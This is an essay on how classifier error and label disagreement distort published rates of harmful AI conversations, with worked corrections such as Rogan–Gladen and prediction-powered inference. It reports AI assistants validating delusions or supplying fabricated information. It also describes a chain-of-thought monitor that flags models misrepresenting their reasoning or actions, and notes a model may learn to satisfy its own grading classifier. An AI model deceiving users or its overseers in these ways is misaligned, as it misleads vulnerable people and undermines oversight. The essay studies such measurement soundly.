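
Some of these disagreements are errors under any policy, such as rating a comment toxic because it contains "you", or harmless because two answer letters were swapped. Others arise from gaps in the policy. One request in HarmBench was for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide had been inflated. One of Cisco's four annotators called it hate speech, and the definition did not address genocide denial. Still others reflect different values, and reading the replies more closely would not settle them. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most replies about regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

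In practice, it is hard to tell these apart. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes people relabelling prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. Their labels matched the originals for 72.5% of prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the share labelled harmful rose by only 2.9 percentage points even though more than a quarter of the labels changed. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among prompts designed to disguise their purpose (18.7%, against 7.0% for the rest), which suggests that some of the original labels did not reflect hidden intent. The remaining changes could be mistakes in either set of labels or differences of opinion.

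Berlin and Swanda argue for one adjudicated label. A company uses the same category to block replies, train classifiers and tell customers what it detects. If each team interprets "harassment" in its own way, the results are inconsistent. They therefore treat disagreement as a sign that the definition is incomplete, and add a ruling.

Other researchers, whom Berlin and Swanda cite, would keep the disagreement. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that it can carry information about the item being labelled, and Plank argued in 2022 that researchers should preserve variation in human labels instead of reducing it to a majority vote. In the same year, Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately, and it did at least as well as one trained on majority labels. Röttger and colleagues, also in 2022, distinguished between instructing annotators to apply one specified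 belief and encouraging them to use their own. Researchers who haven't chosen between the two can't tell whether a dissenting label is a mistake.

Blocking replies requires a single rule, and so does publishing a count, because readers can't interpret a rate of harassment without knowing what counted as harassment. But a single label hides how many cases were close. Henestrosa and colleagues left three replies out of their reference set because each of the three annotators had given them a different label, so their reported kappa of 0.77 between GPT-4o and the human majority excludes the replies people found hardest. Publishing the count under the chosen rule with the range under other reasonable rules would keep that information, and Reiter and colleagues recommend reporting such a range across task designs. Where the dispute is about values, the range should come from people. Models from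 a few companies may share the same biases, as all seven of Yue's models did about the word "you", and their agreement would then make a contested label look settled.

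## What classifier errors do to a published rate

A provider's published rate of misuse or distress is usually the share of conversations that a classifier flagged, called the apparent prevalence. It matches the true prevalence only if the classifier's missed cases and false flags are equal in number. Anyone who knows how often the classifier makes each kind of error can calculate the gap between the two rates.

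### From the true rate to the reported one

A classifier flags some of the true cases, in proportion to its sensitivity, and some of the non-cases, in proportion to its false-positive rate (one minus its specificity). Adding the two groups gives the apparent prevalence:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

In the example of a million conversations, 0.1% were violations, and the classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The apparent prevalence was therefore 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01089, or 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. The table shows the effect of changing only the specificity.

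| Specificity | Flags on true cases | Flags on non-cases | Reported rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 0.09% | 1.00% | 1.09% |
| 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| 99.99% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 100% | 0.09% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

A developer could easily overlook the difference between the first two classifiers. On a test set that was half violations, their accuracy would be 94.5% and 94.95%, but on real traffic the first produces a violation rate nearly six times the second's. The third produces the right rate by luck, because its 100 false flags per million conversations offset the 100 violations it misses.

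Sensitivity matters much less when a category is rare. If the first classifier caught only 45% of violations instead of 90%, it would report 1.04% instead of 1.09%. But if 40% of messages belonged to the category, the classifier with 90% sensitivity would report 36.6%, and nearly all of the error would come from the messages it missed.

The formula also limits how high the false-positive rate can be. If there were no true cases, the share of conversations a classifier flags would equal its false-positive rate. A classifier that flags 0.08% of conversations therefore can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.08% of those that aren't true cases. That error rate is very low, but every flag could still be wrong.

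### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues published enough detail about their rate of 0.076% for readers to test it. They studied how often Claude might leave people "disempowered", meaning that they hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they mainly rated the potential for it. The 0.076% is the rate of severe "reality distortion potential", where the assistant confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information. In one example from the instructions, a user wants to invest their life savings because they believe the phases of the moon predict the price of Bitcoin, and the assistant says this could be "a genuine edge".

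Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,499,397 consumer Claude.ai conversations from between December 12 and 19, 2025. A screener, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and passed 110,233 (7.35%) to Claude Opus 4.5. Opus rated each one for the three kinds of potential and for four "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to the AI. It rated about 1,140 as severe for reality distortion. They calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones.

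To test the ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Users had marked each conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers deliberately included extra conversations that an early version of the classifiers had rated severe.

| Model | Same level as the human | Within one level of the human |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.3% (260 of 350) | 96.3% (337 of 350) |
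| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% (265 of 350) | 90.3% (316 of 350) |

The researchers chose Opus because more of its ratings were within one level of the human's, a measure that counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Sonnet matched the human's level exactly slightly more often, but a difference of five ratings in 350 means little. Checking the 0.076% would require knowing how often Opus rated a conversation severe when the human did not, and neither column contains that. The totals also combine seven scales, and only 50 of the ratings are for reality distortion. Only one person did the human labelling, so the data can't show how often two people would have agreed.

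The researchers tested the screener on a larger sample, running both it and the full classifiers on 5,000 feedback conversations. The screener discarded 12.07% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale, and 11.70% of those it rated that way for one of the three kinds of disempowerment potential. If the screener also discarded 11.7% of the severe reality distortion cases in the main study, the rate would have been 0.086% without it. The true loss may be smaller, since the screener kept severe cases more often than mild ones. But it discarded 92.65% of all conversations in the main study, compared with 78.4% in the test, so ordinary traffic evidently differs from feedback data, and the share of severe cases discarded could differ too.

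### How many of the 1,140 could be false?

The severe cases make up about 1.03% of the 110,233 conversations that Opus read. Small false-positive rates within that group would therefore account for much of the total:

| False-positive rate among conversations Opus read | False severe ratings | Share of the 1,140 | Rate left after removing them |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | about 110 | 10% | 0.069% |
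| 0.5% | about 550 | 48% | 0.039% |
| 1% | about 1,100 | 97% | 0.003% |

Fifty conversations are too few to distinguish between these rows. Even if Opus had rated 50 non-severe conversations without calling any of them severe, its false-positive rate could still be almost 6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% would take about 600 such conversations with no errors.

Most false severe ratings probably come from conversations that are moderately bad. The instructions separate the two levels by factors such as how implausible the belief is, how much is at stake and how rarely the user objects, and they leave the model to weigh them. Sharma and colleagues later grouped 7,200 conversations that Opus had rated moderate or severe for reality distortion. If that was every conversation with those ratings, about 6,060 were rated moderate. Half of the severe ratings would then be false if Opus had mistaken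 only about 9% of the truly moderate conversations for severe ones. That error rate is plausible, since Opus disagreed with the human on a quarter of all ratings in the validation test.

The researchers argue that false positives are rare for two related classifiers. These classifiers look for "actualized" disempowerment, such as when a user acts on a false belief or regrets sending a message that Claude wrote. The researchers adjusted the classifiers' instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of positive examples from the feedback data. They reason that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections when they scanned the larger dataset the examples came from.

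This argument shows only that false positives are a small share of all conversations, which is already clear from the low rate. They could still be a large share of the flags. In the main study, the classifier for false beliefs flagged 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. A handful of examples from another dataset, which the researchers had also used to write the instructions, is weak evidence about those 720. The researchers also make the argument only for actualized disempowerment, not for the severity ratings.

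Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the screener may reduce false positives, although they didn't test this. The screener removes 93% of conversations before Opus rates them, so Opus has fewer to misjudge. But most of the removed conversations are about topics such as programming, which Opus would probably have rated correctly. Conversations about religion, conspiracies or a partner's behaviour are easier to misjudge, and most of these presumably still reach Opus.

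The pattern of results gives some support to the ratings. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If Opus were making mistakes at random, the two rates would be closer. Moderate or severe potential was also more common where users seemed vulnerable or dependent, as one would expect if the ratings are valid. However, Opus rated both from the same transcript, so a misreading could affect both.

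There is also direct evidence that Opus made a systematic error. One amplifying factor, "authority projection", covers users who treat the AI as their superior, for instance by calling it "Master". In the clusters of conversations Opus flagged, the second most common relationship was the reverse, with users requiring the AI to call them "Master" or to act as their servant. The researchers noticed the error because it was frequent enough to form visible clusters, whereas scattered, unrelated mistakes would have been much harder to see.

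This evidence shows that severe cases exist and that Opus wrongly rates few ordinary conversations as severe. The true rate could still be 0.076%, half that or, if Opus misses many severe cases, twice that. Sampling error alone would put the rate between about 0.072% and 0.080%, but that interval holds only if every label is correct. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as "high-precision estimates". Reading 100 of the severe cases would have narrowed the range of plausible rates considerably, but the researchers did not look at ordinary users' conversations, for privacy reasons.

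Researchers studying conversations with Claude say their rates of actualized disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because people may regret following Claude's advice without returning to tell it. That is a good reason to think the classifiers miss many cases. But the rates are a lower bound only if the missed cases outnumber the false flags, and nobody has counted either.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

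The same questions apply to OpenAI's October 2025 estimates. OpenAI estimated rates of 0.07% of weekly users for psychosis or mania, 0.15% of weekly users for suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages for potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The announcement gives no sample size, sensitivity or specificity for any of them, so readers can only work out which error rates would matter.

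The technology newsletter Platformer converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people. Based on more than 800 million weekly users, it reported 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million whose conversations indicate plans to harm themselves. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.035% of users each week, 280,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives. If it wrongly flagged 0.07%, all 560,000 would be. OpenAI's wording was more cautious than the newsletter's. It referred to "possible signs" of psychosis or mania and "potential" suicidal planning, and a flag for possible signs can be correct even if the person is well.

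False flags inflate a rate more when it counts users instead of messages. Suppose each user sends 25 messages a week, one flagged message is enough to count the user, and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. False flags would then make up 0.001% of messages, a tenth of the published message rate for psychosis or mania. But they would mostly fall on different people, so about 0.025% of users would receive one, more than a third of the published user rate. Correct flags fall on fewer people, since someone in a manic episode may send dozens of messages that show it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turns flagged messages into a count of users. Requiring several flagged messages per user would remove most of these errors, but it would also miss people who mention suicide only once.

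The rate also depends on the time period it covers. A monthly rate would be about the same as the weekly one if the same people were flagged every week, and about four times as high if different people were flagged each week.

OpenAI calls its estimates initial and says they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve and as its users' behaviour changes. It also says that later measurements may not be comparable with these, and that some users show signs of more than one problem. Adding up the three rates would therefore count those users more than once.

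It also reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the model's responses to serious mental-health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. They were judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether the user showed signs of psychosis. Clinicians did help to review the definitions, which makes it more likely that the classifier looks for the right things. They could measure how often it finds them only by labelling a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations.

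In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on context from earlier conversations. It reported test results, such as a 50% improvement in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but no new estimate of how many users are affected. A new estimate that used this context might flag people whose separate messages all look harmless, so the rate could rise without any change in users' mental health.

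### Trends

A provider that replaces its classifier can accidentally create a false trend. If the true rate stays at 0.1% and sensitivity at 90%, but specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.8% with the new classifier, the reported rate rises from 0.19% to 0.29%, which looks like a 53% increase in misuse. The two OpenAI models that labelled tweets for hate speech in Reiter and colleagues' study differed by even more.

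Keeping the same classifier avoids this problem, but it can hide real changes. If the true rate of misuse doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the published rate from a classifier with 99% specificity rises by only 8%, from 1.09% to 1.18%. With 99.9% specificity, it would rise by 47%.

Sharma and colleagues used one set of classifiers to rate more than 500,000 conversations from the feedback data, dating from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise came at about the same time as the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it was spread over several months, so the researchers doubt that the new models alone explain it.

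The researchers considered other causes. Risky subjects such as relationships did become more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable. The people who give feedback may also have changed. For instance, as models improved, fewer users would have had reason to complain about wrong answers, so a larger share of the feedback would be about emotional conversations. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

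Classifier error could also explain the rise, even though the classifier stayed the same. Newer models write differently, and if Opus 4.5 tends to mistake a warm or emphatic style for agreement, a shift toward that style would raise the rate. Longer conversations could also raise it, because they contain more messages in which to find a worrying pattern. Human ratings of a few hundred conversations from the start and end of the period could show whether the error rates had changed.

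The researchers used feedback data because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. That limit also makes past trends in ordinary traffic difficult to correct. A company that changes its classifier can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and measure the difference, but it can't relabel conversations it has already deleted.

Classifier errors can also distort a measured improvement in a model. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its mental-health guidelines by 65% in real traffic. If its classifier wrongly flags a fixed share of good responses, the true reduction was greater than 65%, because those false flags are counted both before and after the update. But OpenAI uses the same guidelines to train and measure the model, so the model may have learned to write in a way that satisfies the classifier. In that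 case, the true reduction was smaller.

### Differences between groups

If a classifier makes more mistakes about one group than another, it can reverse a comparison between them. In this invented example, its sensitivity is 90% for both groups:

| | True rate | False-positive rate | Reported rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| Group B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.39% |

Violations are twice as common in group A, but the classifier reports a higher rate for group B, even though its specificity is at least 99.7% in both groups.

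Yue found a reversal of this kind in real data by comparing language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. In the crowd's labels, toxicity fell slightly, by 0.12 percentage points for each further level of reply, but in Claude Haiku 5.5's labels it rose by 0.93 points per level. The rise matches researchers' long-held belief that online discussions become more toxic as they go on. It adds 4.7 points between the first comment in a thread and the fifth level of replies, a large increase given that the crowd labeled only 7.6% of all comments toxic.

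This happened because the models tended to misclassify "you" as a sign of hostility. People deep in a thread are usually answering someone, so they say "you" more often. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, "you" or a form of it appeared in 23% of those that started a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. Haiku therefore made more false flags at each successive level. When Yue compared only comments with the same number of these words, Haiku's trend no longer differed from the crowd's. Replacing "you" with "they" throughout a sample removed two-thirds of the difference.

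Yue also shows exactly how errors distort such a comparison. If the trend is a straight-line slope, then

measured slope − true slope = (sensitivity − false-positive rate − 1) × true slope + F + S

F is the effect of changes in the false-positive rate with depth, and S is the effect of changes in sensitivity with depth. When the error rates are the same at every depth, F and S are zero on average. The measured slope is then the true slope multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. This makes it too shallow, but it has the correct sign as long as the classifier flags toxic comments more often than others. Under that condition, only error rates that vary with depth can create a false trend or reverse a real one. For Haiku, F made up 90% of the distortion.

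In a small example of Yue's, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth of a thread, and a classifier catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments that start threads, and this error rate rises by one percentage point with each level of reply. The measured toxicity rate therefore rises by 0.9 points per level, from 12.5% at the start to 17.9% six replies down, although the true rate stays at 10%.

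That classifier's kappa with the true labels is 0.58, which many papers would call "moderate" agreement. Even a much higher kappa doesn't guarantee that a measured trend has the right direction. On the news comments, labels from a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could give any slope from −1.30 to +1.65. In one comparison where Haiku and Google's Gemma each flagged as many comments as the crowd, Haiku agreed with the crowd better, with a kappa of 0.31 against Gemma's 0.26. But Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's showed it falling, as the crowd's did.

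Some obvious remedies increased the distortion. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic raised it from 1.24 to about 1.50 points per level, and letting Haiku reason at length before answering raised it to 2.07. Showing Haiku the comment being answered didn't help. The textbook correction for known error rates more than doubled Haiku's false rise, because it assumes that these rates are the same at every depth.

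Most of the rise was very likely an error by the models rather than subtle hostility that the crowd missed. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive, Yue found that Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without a "you" and 42.9% of those with four or more. A separate group of raters, who could see the comment above each reply, didn't find a rise with depth either. The effect of replacing the pronouns also supports this conclusion.

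Thresholds can distort comparisons too. Yue used two older classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP, to measure how much the share of toxic comments on an article rises each time the number of comments doubles. At their usual thresholds, Detoxify flagged 3.8% of comments and IMSYPP flagged 37.3%, and the estimated increases were 0.15 and 1.58 percentage points. With thresholds set so that each classifier flagged as many comments as the crowd did, the estimates were 0.32 and 0.34, compared with 0.32 from the crowd's labels. Unlike the bias about "you", this disagreement came almost entirely from the thresholds.

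Errors like these are unlikely to explain all of the difference that Sharma and colleagues found between conversations about relationships and software. For errors alone to produce it, the share of conversations that Opus wrongly flags would have to be about 7 percentage points higher for relationships than for software. Smaller differences, such as the one between relationships (8%) and health (5%), are less certain because 50 test conversations are too few to measure the error rate for each subject.

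The definition of a category can bias a comparison. Sharma and colleagues report that users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They suggest that people may like such conversations in the short term. But they instructed Opus to give a lower rating for reality distortion when the user keeps questioning or contradicting the AI, and users who do that are presumably less likely to approve of the conversation. Some of the link between high ratings and approval may therefore come from the definition. Rating the same conversations again without that criterion would show how much.

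### What a rate leaves out

Even with perfect labels, a rate depends on which conversations the provider includes in the total. If the provider filters out half the conversations and none of them were cases, the rate doubles. If the filter removes mostly cases, the rate can fall almost to zero.

For the study published as *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, Anthropic removed the conversations that its classifiers flagged as breaking its usage policies, then shared the remaining 249,834. It removed fewer than 5% of the conversations, so the removal could hardly change the share in which people led the work. But anyone who tried to estimate misuse from the remaining data would find very little, and most of it would be violations that the classifiers had missed.

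OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use left out more groups. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, it excluded business, enterprise and education accounts, as well as the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. It also excluded deleted and banned accounts, and people who were logged out, were under 18 or had opted out of having their data used for training. These exclusions suit a study of ordinary adult use. In a study of misuse, excluding banned accounts would remove many of the worst offenders, and in a study of emotional dependence, excluding teenagers could matter a great deal. OpenAI's announcement of its mental-health estimates doesn't specify whether the same exclusions apply to them.

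OpenAI notes that its weekly user count may also be slightly too high, because one person can have several accounts or devices. Someone in distress who uses two accounts but mentions suicide on only one counts as two users, only one of whom is flagged.

The rate of 0.076% in Sharma and colleagues' study also depends on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations were about software. If none of these were severe cases, the rate for the rest was about 0.13%. An assistant with fewer programmers among its users could therefore have a higher overall rate even if it behaved the same way. The screener also filtered out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, on the grounds that Claude should not be empowering such users. Those conversations still count in the total of 1,499,397, but they could not be counted as severe.

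Outsiders can rarely recalculate a rate with a different total, because the companies hold the data. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which Reuel helps lead. The Observatory combines seven existing collections of real conversations, all gathered with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. They contain 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models.

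With open data, researchers can apply several filters and definitions to the same conversations and see how much the results change. A collection of 24,521 conversations is plenty for studying common uses. But if severe reality distortion were as common in that collection as in Claude's traffic, it would contain about 19 cases, and chance alone could make that number roughly 10 to 28. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would add about 25 false positives.

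## Correcting counts with a sample of human labels

If people label some of the conversations that a classifier has already labelled, a provider can measure how often the classifier is wrong and correct its count. The conversations with both kinds of label form a calibration sample. Methods for using this sample differ mainly in their assumptions about the classifier's errors.

### The simplest correction: deception by GPT-5

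A provider that knows its classifier's precision and recall can multiply the flag rate by the precision, which removes the false flags, and divide by the recall, which adds the missed cases:

corrected rate = flag rate × precision / recall

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model, gives the flag rate, precision and recall of a monitor for deception. OpenAI ran the monitor on a large set of conversations representative of real use. It read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering, to detect responses that misrepresented this reasoning or what the model had done. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset, its precision was 81% and its recall 84%. The corrected rate is therefore 4.8% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 4.6% for o3, and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. Both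 are close to the flag rates because the false flags and missed cases nearly cancel out.

This correction works only if the monitor was as precise on real conversations as on the internal dataset. Precision depends on how common deceptive responses are, and OpenAI doesn't say what share of the dataset was deceptive. If half of it was, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of honest responses. Its error rate can't have been that high on real conversations, because it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses.

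The monitor's precision is also unlikely to be the same for both models. Suppose it wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses from each. Its precision would be 80% for o3 but only 53% for gpt-5-thinking, because gpt-5-thinking deceives less often. The corrected rates would then be 4.6% and 1.3%. By that calculation, o3 deceived 3.5 times as often as gpt-5-thinking, compared with 2.3 times based on the flag rates.

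OpenAI warns in its later system card for GPT-5.5 that estimates of this kind "likely also exhibit meaningful bias". It had measured GPT-5.4 Thinking on its real replies and on new replies to the same sort of prompts, and the two rates differed. OpenAI also suspects that its software for removing personal details causes some replies to be falsely flagged as containing fabricated facts, perhaps more often for one model than the other.

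### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Sensitivity and specificity don't change merely because cases become rarer, so they carry over from a test set to live traffic better than precision does. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to use them to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula for apparent prevalence for the true prevalence:

prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

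The provider measures sensitivity on conversations that people have labelled as violations and specificity on those labelled as innocent, then enters both into the formula with the flag rate from live traffic. The numerator is that flag rate minus the rate at which the classifier would flag conversations if none were violations, and the denominator is Youden's J.

The table applies the formula to the classifier from the earlier example, which flags 1.09% of a million conversations and has a sensitivity of 90%. The true prevalence is 0.10%.

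| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---:|---:|
| 99.2% | 0.32% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 98.8% | −0.13% |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in the specificity can triple the estimate or make it negative. A test on 1,000 innocent conversations could not reliably distinguish specificities of 99.2%, 99.0% and 98.8%, since they would produce about 8, 10 and 12 false flags. The provider would need labels for about 48,000 innocent conversations to estimate the prevalence to within 0.1 percentage points, and even that margin is as large as the true rate. By contrast, assuming a sensitivity of 70% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.13%.

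An analyst who gets a negative estimate usually reports zero, which hides how uncertain the estimate is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead restricts the error rates to a plausible range while fitting them. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate more stable when there are few labels.

A practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is that the labelled conversations need not come from the traffic that the provider wants to measure, provided the classifier's error rates are the same in both. But measuring the error rates once and reusing them can go wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how. Fiedler had a language model, Mistral Large, mark answers to biology exam questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Because the questions had known answers, Fiedler also knew that Gemma was 4.8 percentage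 points more accurate than Qwen.

Mistral's uncorrected marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting them with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points. The correction moved the estimate further from the true difference, which lay outside the interval. Mistral was much better at marking Qwen's answers (a J of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09), and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to show which model did better. A provider would take the same risk if it corrected this year's misuse rate with error rates measured on conversations with last year's model.

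### Averaging calibrated scores

A classifier that returns scores gives more information than one that only flags, but a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance that the conversation is a violation. In score calibration, the provider has people label conversations across the range of scores and fits a curve that converts each raw score into a probability. It then applies the curve to every conversation and averages the results to estimate the violation rate. Ten conversations that each have a probability of 0.1 add one violation to the estimated count, but the method doesn't identify which conversations are violations.

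There are several ways to fit the curve. The simplest is to divide the scores into ranges and use the share of true cases in each range. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can only rise, so a higher score never gets a lower probability. It can follow a curve of almost any rising shape but needs many labels. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

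probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the classifier's probability by a single adjustable constant, which makes an overconfident classifier's probabilities less extreme. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the constant, so this method can't fully correct a classifier that flags too often.

For rare harms, the lowest scores need the most careful calibration because nearly all conversations have them. In the running example, an unflagged conversation has about a 0.01% chance of being a violation. If the curve gave 0.05% instead, the estimated prevalence would rise from 0.10% to 0.14%. That error in the curve would be invisible on an ordinary calibration chart, which runs from 0 to 1.

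A calibration curve may also become less accurate when the traffic changes. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that calibration is defined for a particular set of data, and that a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated on different data. In the simulations of *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), several methods of estimating prevalence became less accurate as the error in the scores grew, and their intervals contained the true value less often.

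Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain which kinds of change each method can handle. Averaging calibrated scores assumes a stable calibration curve, meaning that a conversation with a given score is as likely to be a violation as before. The Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes that violations and innocent conversations each get the same mix of scores as before, and that only their proportions change. When the flags change, the estimate responds too little if the first assumption is wrong and too much if the second is wrong.

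The table shows both effects in the running example. The calibrated average counts each flagged conversation as 0.083 of a violation and each unflagged one as 0.0001, values that were correct at the start.

| Change in the traffic | True rate | Flags per million | Average of calibrated scores | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.10% | 10,890 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Violations double | 0.20% | 11,780 | 0.11% | 0.20% |
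| False-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1% | 0.10% | 11,889 | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| False-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.9% | 0.10% | 9,891 | 0.09% | −0.01% |

A doubling of misuse and a slight worsening of the classifier produce almost the same number of flags. The calibrated average barely changes in either case, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate doubles in both. Telling the two cases apart requires new human labels.

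Wu and Resnick used such methods to estimate the share of comments on news topics that were toxic during 2022. They calibrated the scores of Perspective, a Google moderation tool, on comments from August 2021 that crowd workers had labelled, then estimated the rate for each later week. The averages were 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Their simulations also showed that a wrong assumption about a classifier's errors affects the estimate less when the classifier is more accurate, because there is less error to correct.

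### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes no assumption about how the classifier's errors are distributed. The provider runs the classifier on all the conversations, then draws a random sample of them for people to label. For each conversation in the sample, it subtracts the classifier's label from the human one, counting a violation as 1 and anything else as 0. The average difference estimates the classifier's bias, and adding it to the flag rate removes that bias:

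estimate = classifier's average over all conversations + average of (human label − classifier label) in the sample

A random sample of 10,000 from the running example would contain about 10 violations and 109 flags. The average difference would be (10 − 109) / 10,000 = −0.99%, so the estimate would be 1.09% − 0.99% = 0.10%. The correction works even if the errors are concentrated in one language or topic, because a random sample contains them in the right proportions. But the sample must come from the same traffic as the count, so neither last year's conversations nor a public collection such as WildChat would work.

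The estimate is unbiased, but its 95% margin of error is about ±0.20 percentage points, twice the rate itself. If the provider used only the 10,000 human labels, the margin would be ±0.06 points. The classifier makes the estimate worse because the sample contains about 100 false flags, and chance can raise or lower that number by 20, which is more than the number of violations in the sample.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by reducing the classifier's influence. It starts from the human labels and multiplies the classifier's contribution by a number, λ:

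estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (classifier's average over all conversations − classifier's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 removes the classifier's influence. The provider chooses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error. In this example, that λ is about 0.08 and the margin is ±0.06 points, hardly better than with human labels alone.

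A classifier's usefulness depends on the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a model's labels are worth using when this value is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. For the classifier in the example, it is 0.07. If the specificity were 99.99% instead of 99%, the squared correlation would be 0.81, and PPI++ would cut the margin to ±0.03 points.

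Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these estimators in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that with a large random calibration sample, ordinary prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. Their simulations used 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35–55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the classifier was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

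The researchers also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two AI models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted which reply people had preferred when Claude Opus 4 was compared with each of three other models. The researchers then used a random tenth of the human votes to correct the predictions. They repeated the correction 1,000 times with different samples and calculated 90% intervals each time.

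| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width of the interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|
| No correction | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the contest and the model | Not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly over 90% | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27–30 |

These results are strong evidence that PPI++ works better than Rogan–Gladen when a provider can label a random sample. But Chen and colleagues simulated only prevalences between 10% and 90%, and the true win rates were all close to 50%. With 200 labels and a prevalence of 0.1%, the sample would usually contain no violations, and no choice of λ could compensate for their absence.

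Very small samples are a problem even for common categories. Arawjo's software gives no corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels. Correction is still needed when agreement with people is high, because a small but consistent bias can look like a real difference. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on uncorrected scores often found differences that did not exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this happened most when agreement with people was "almost perfect".

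### Sampling for rare harms

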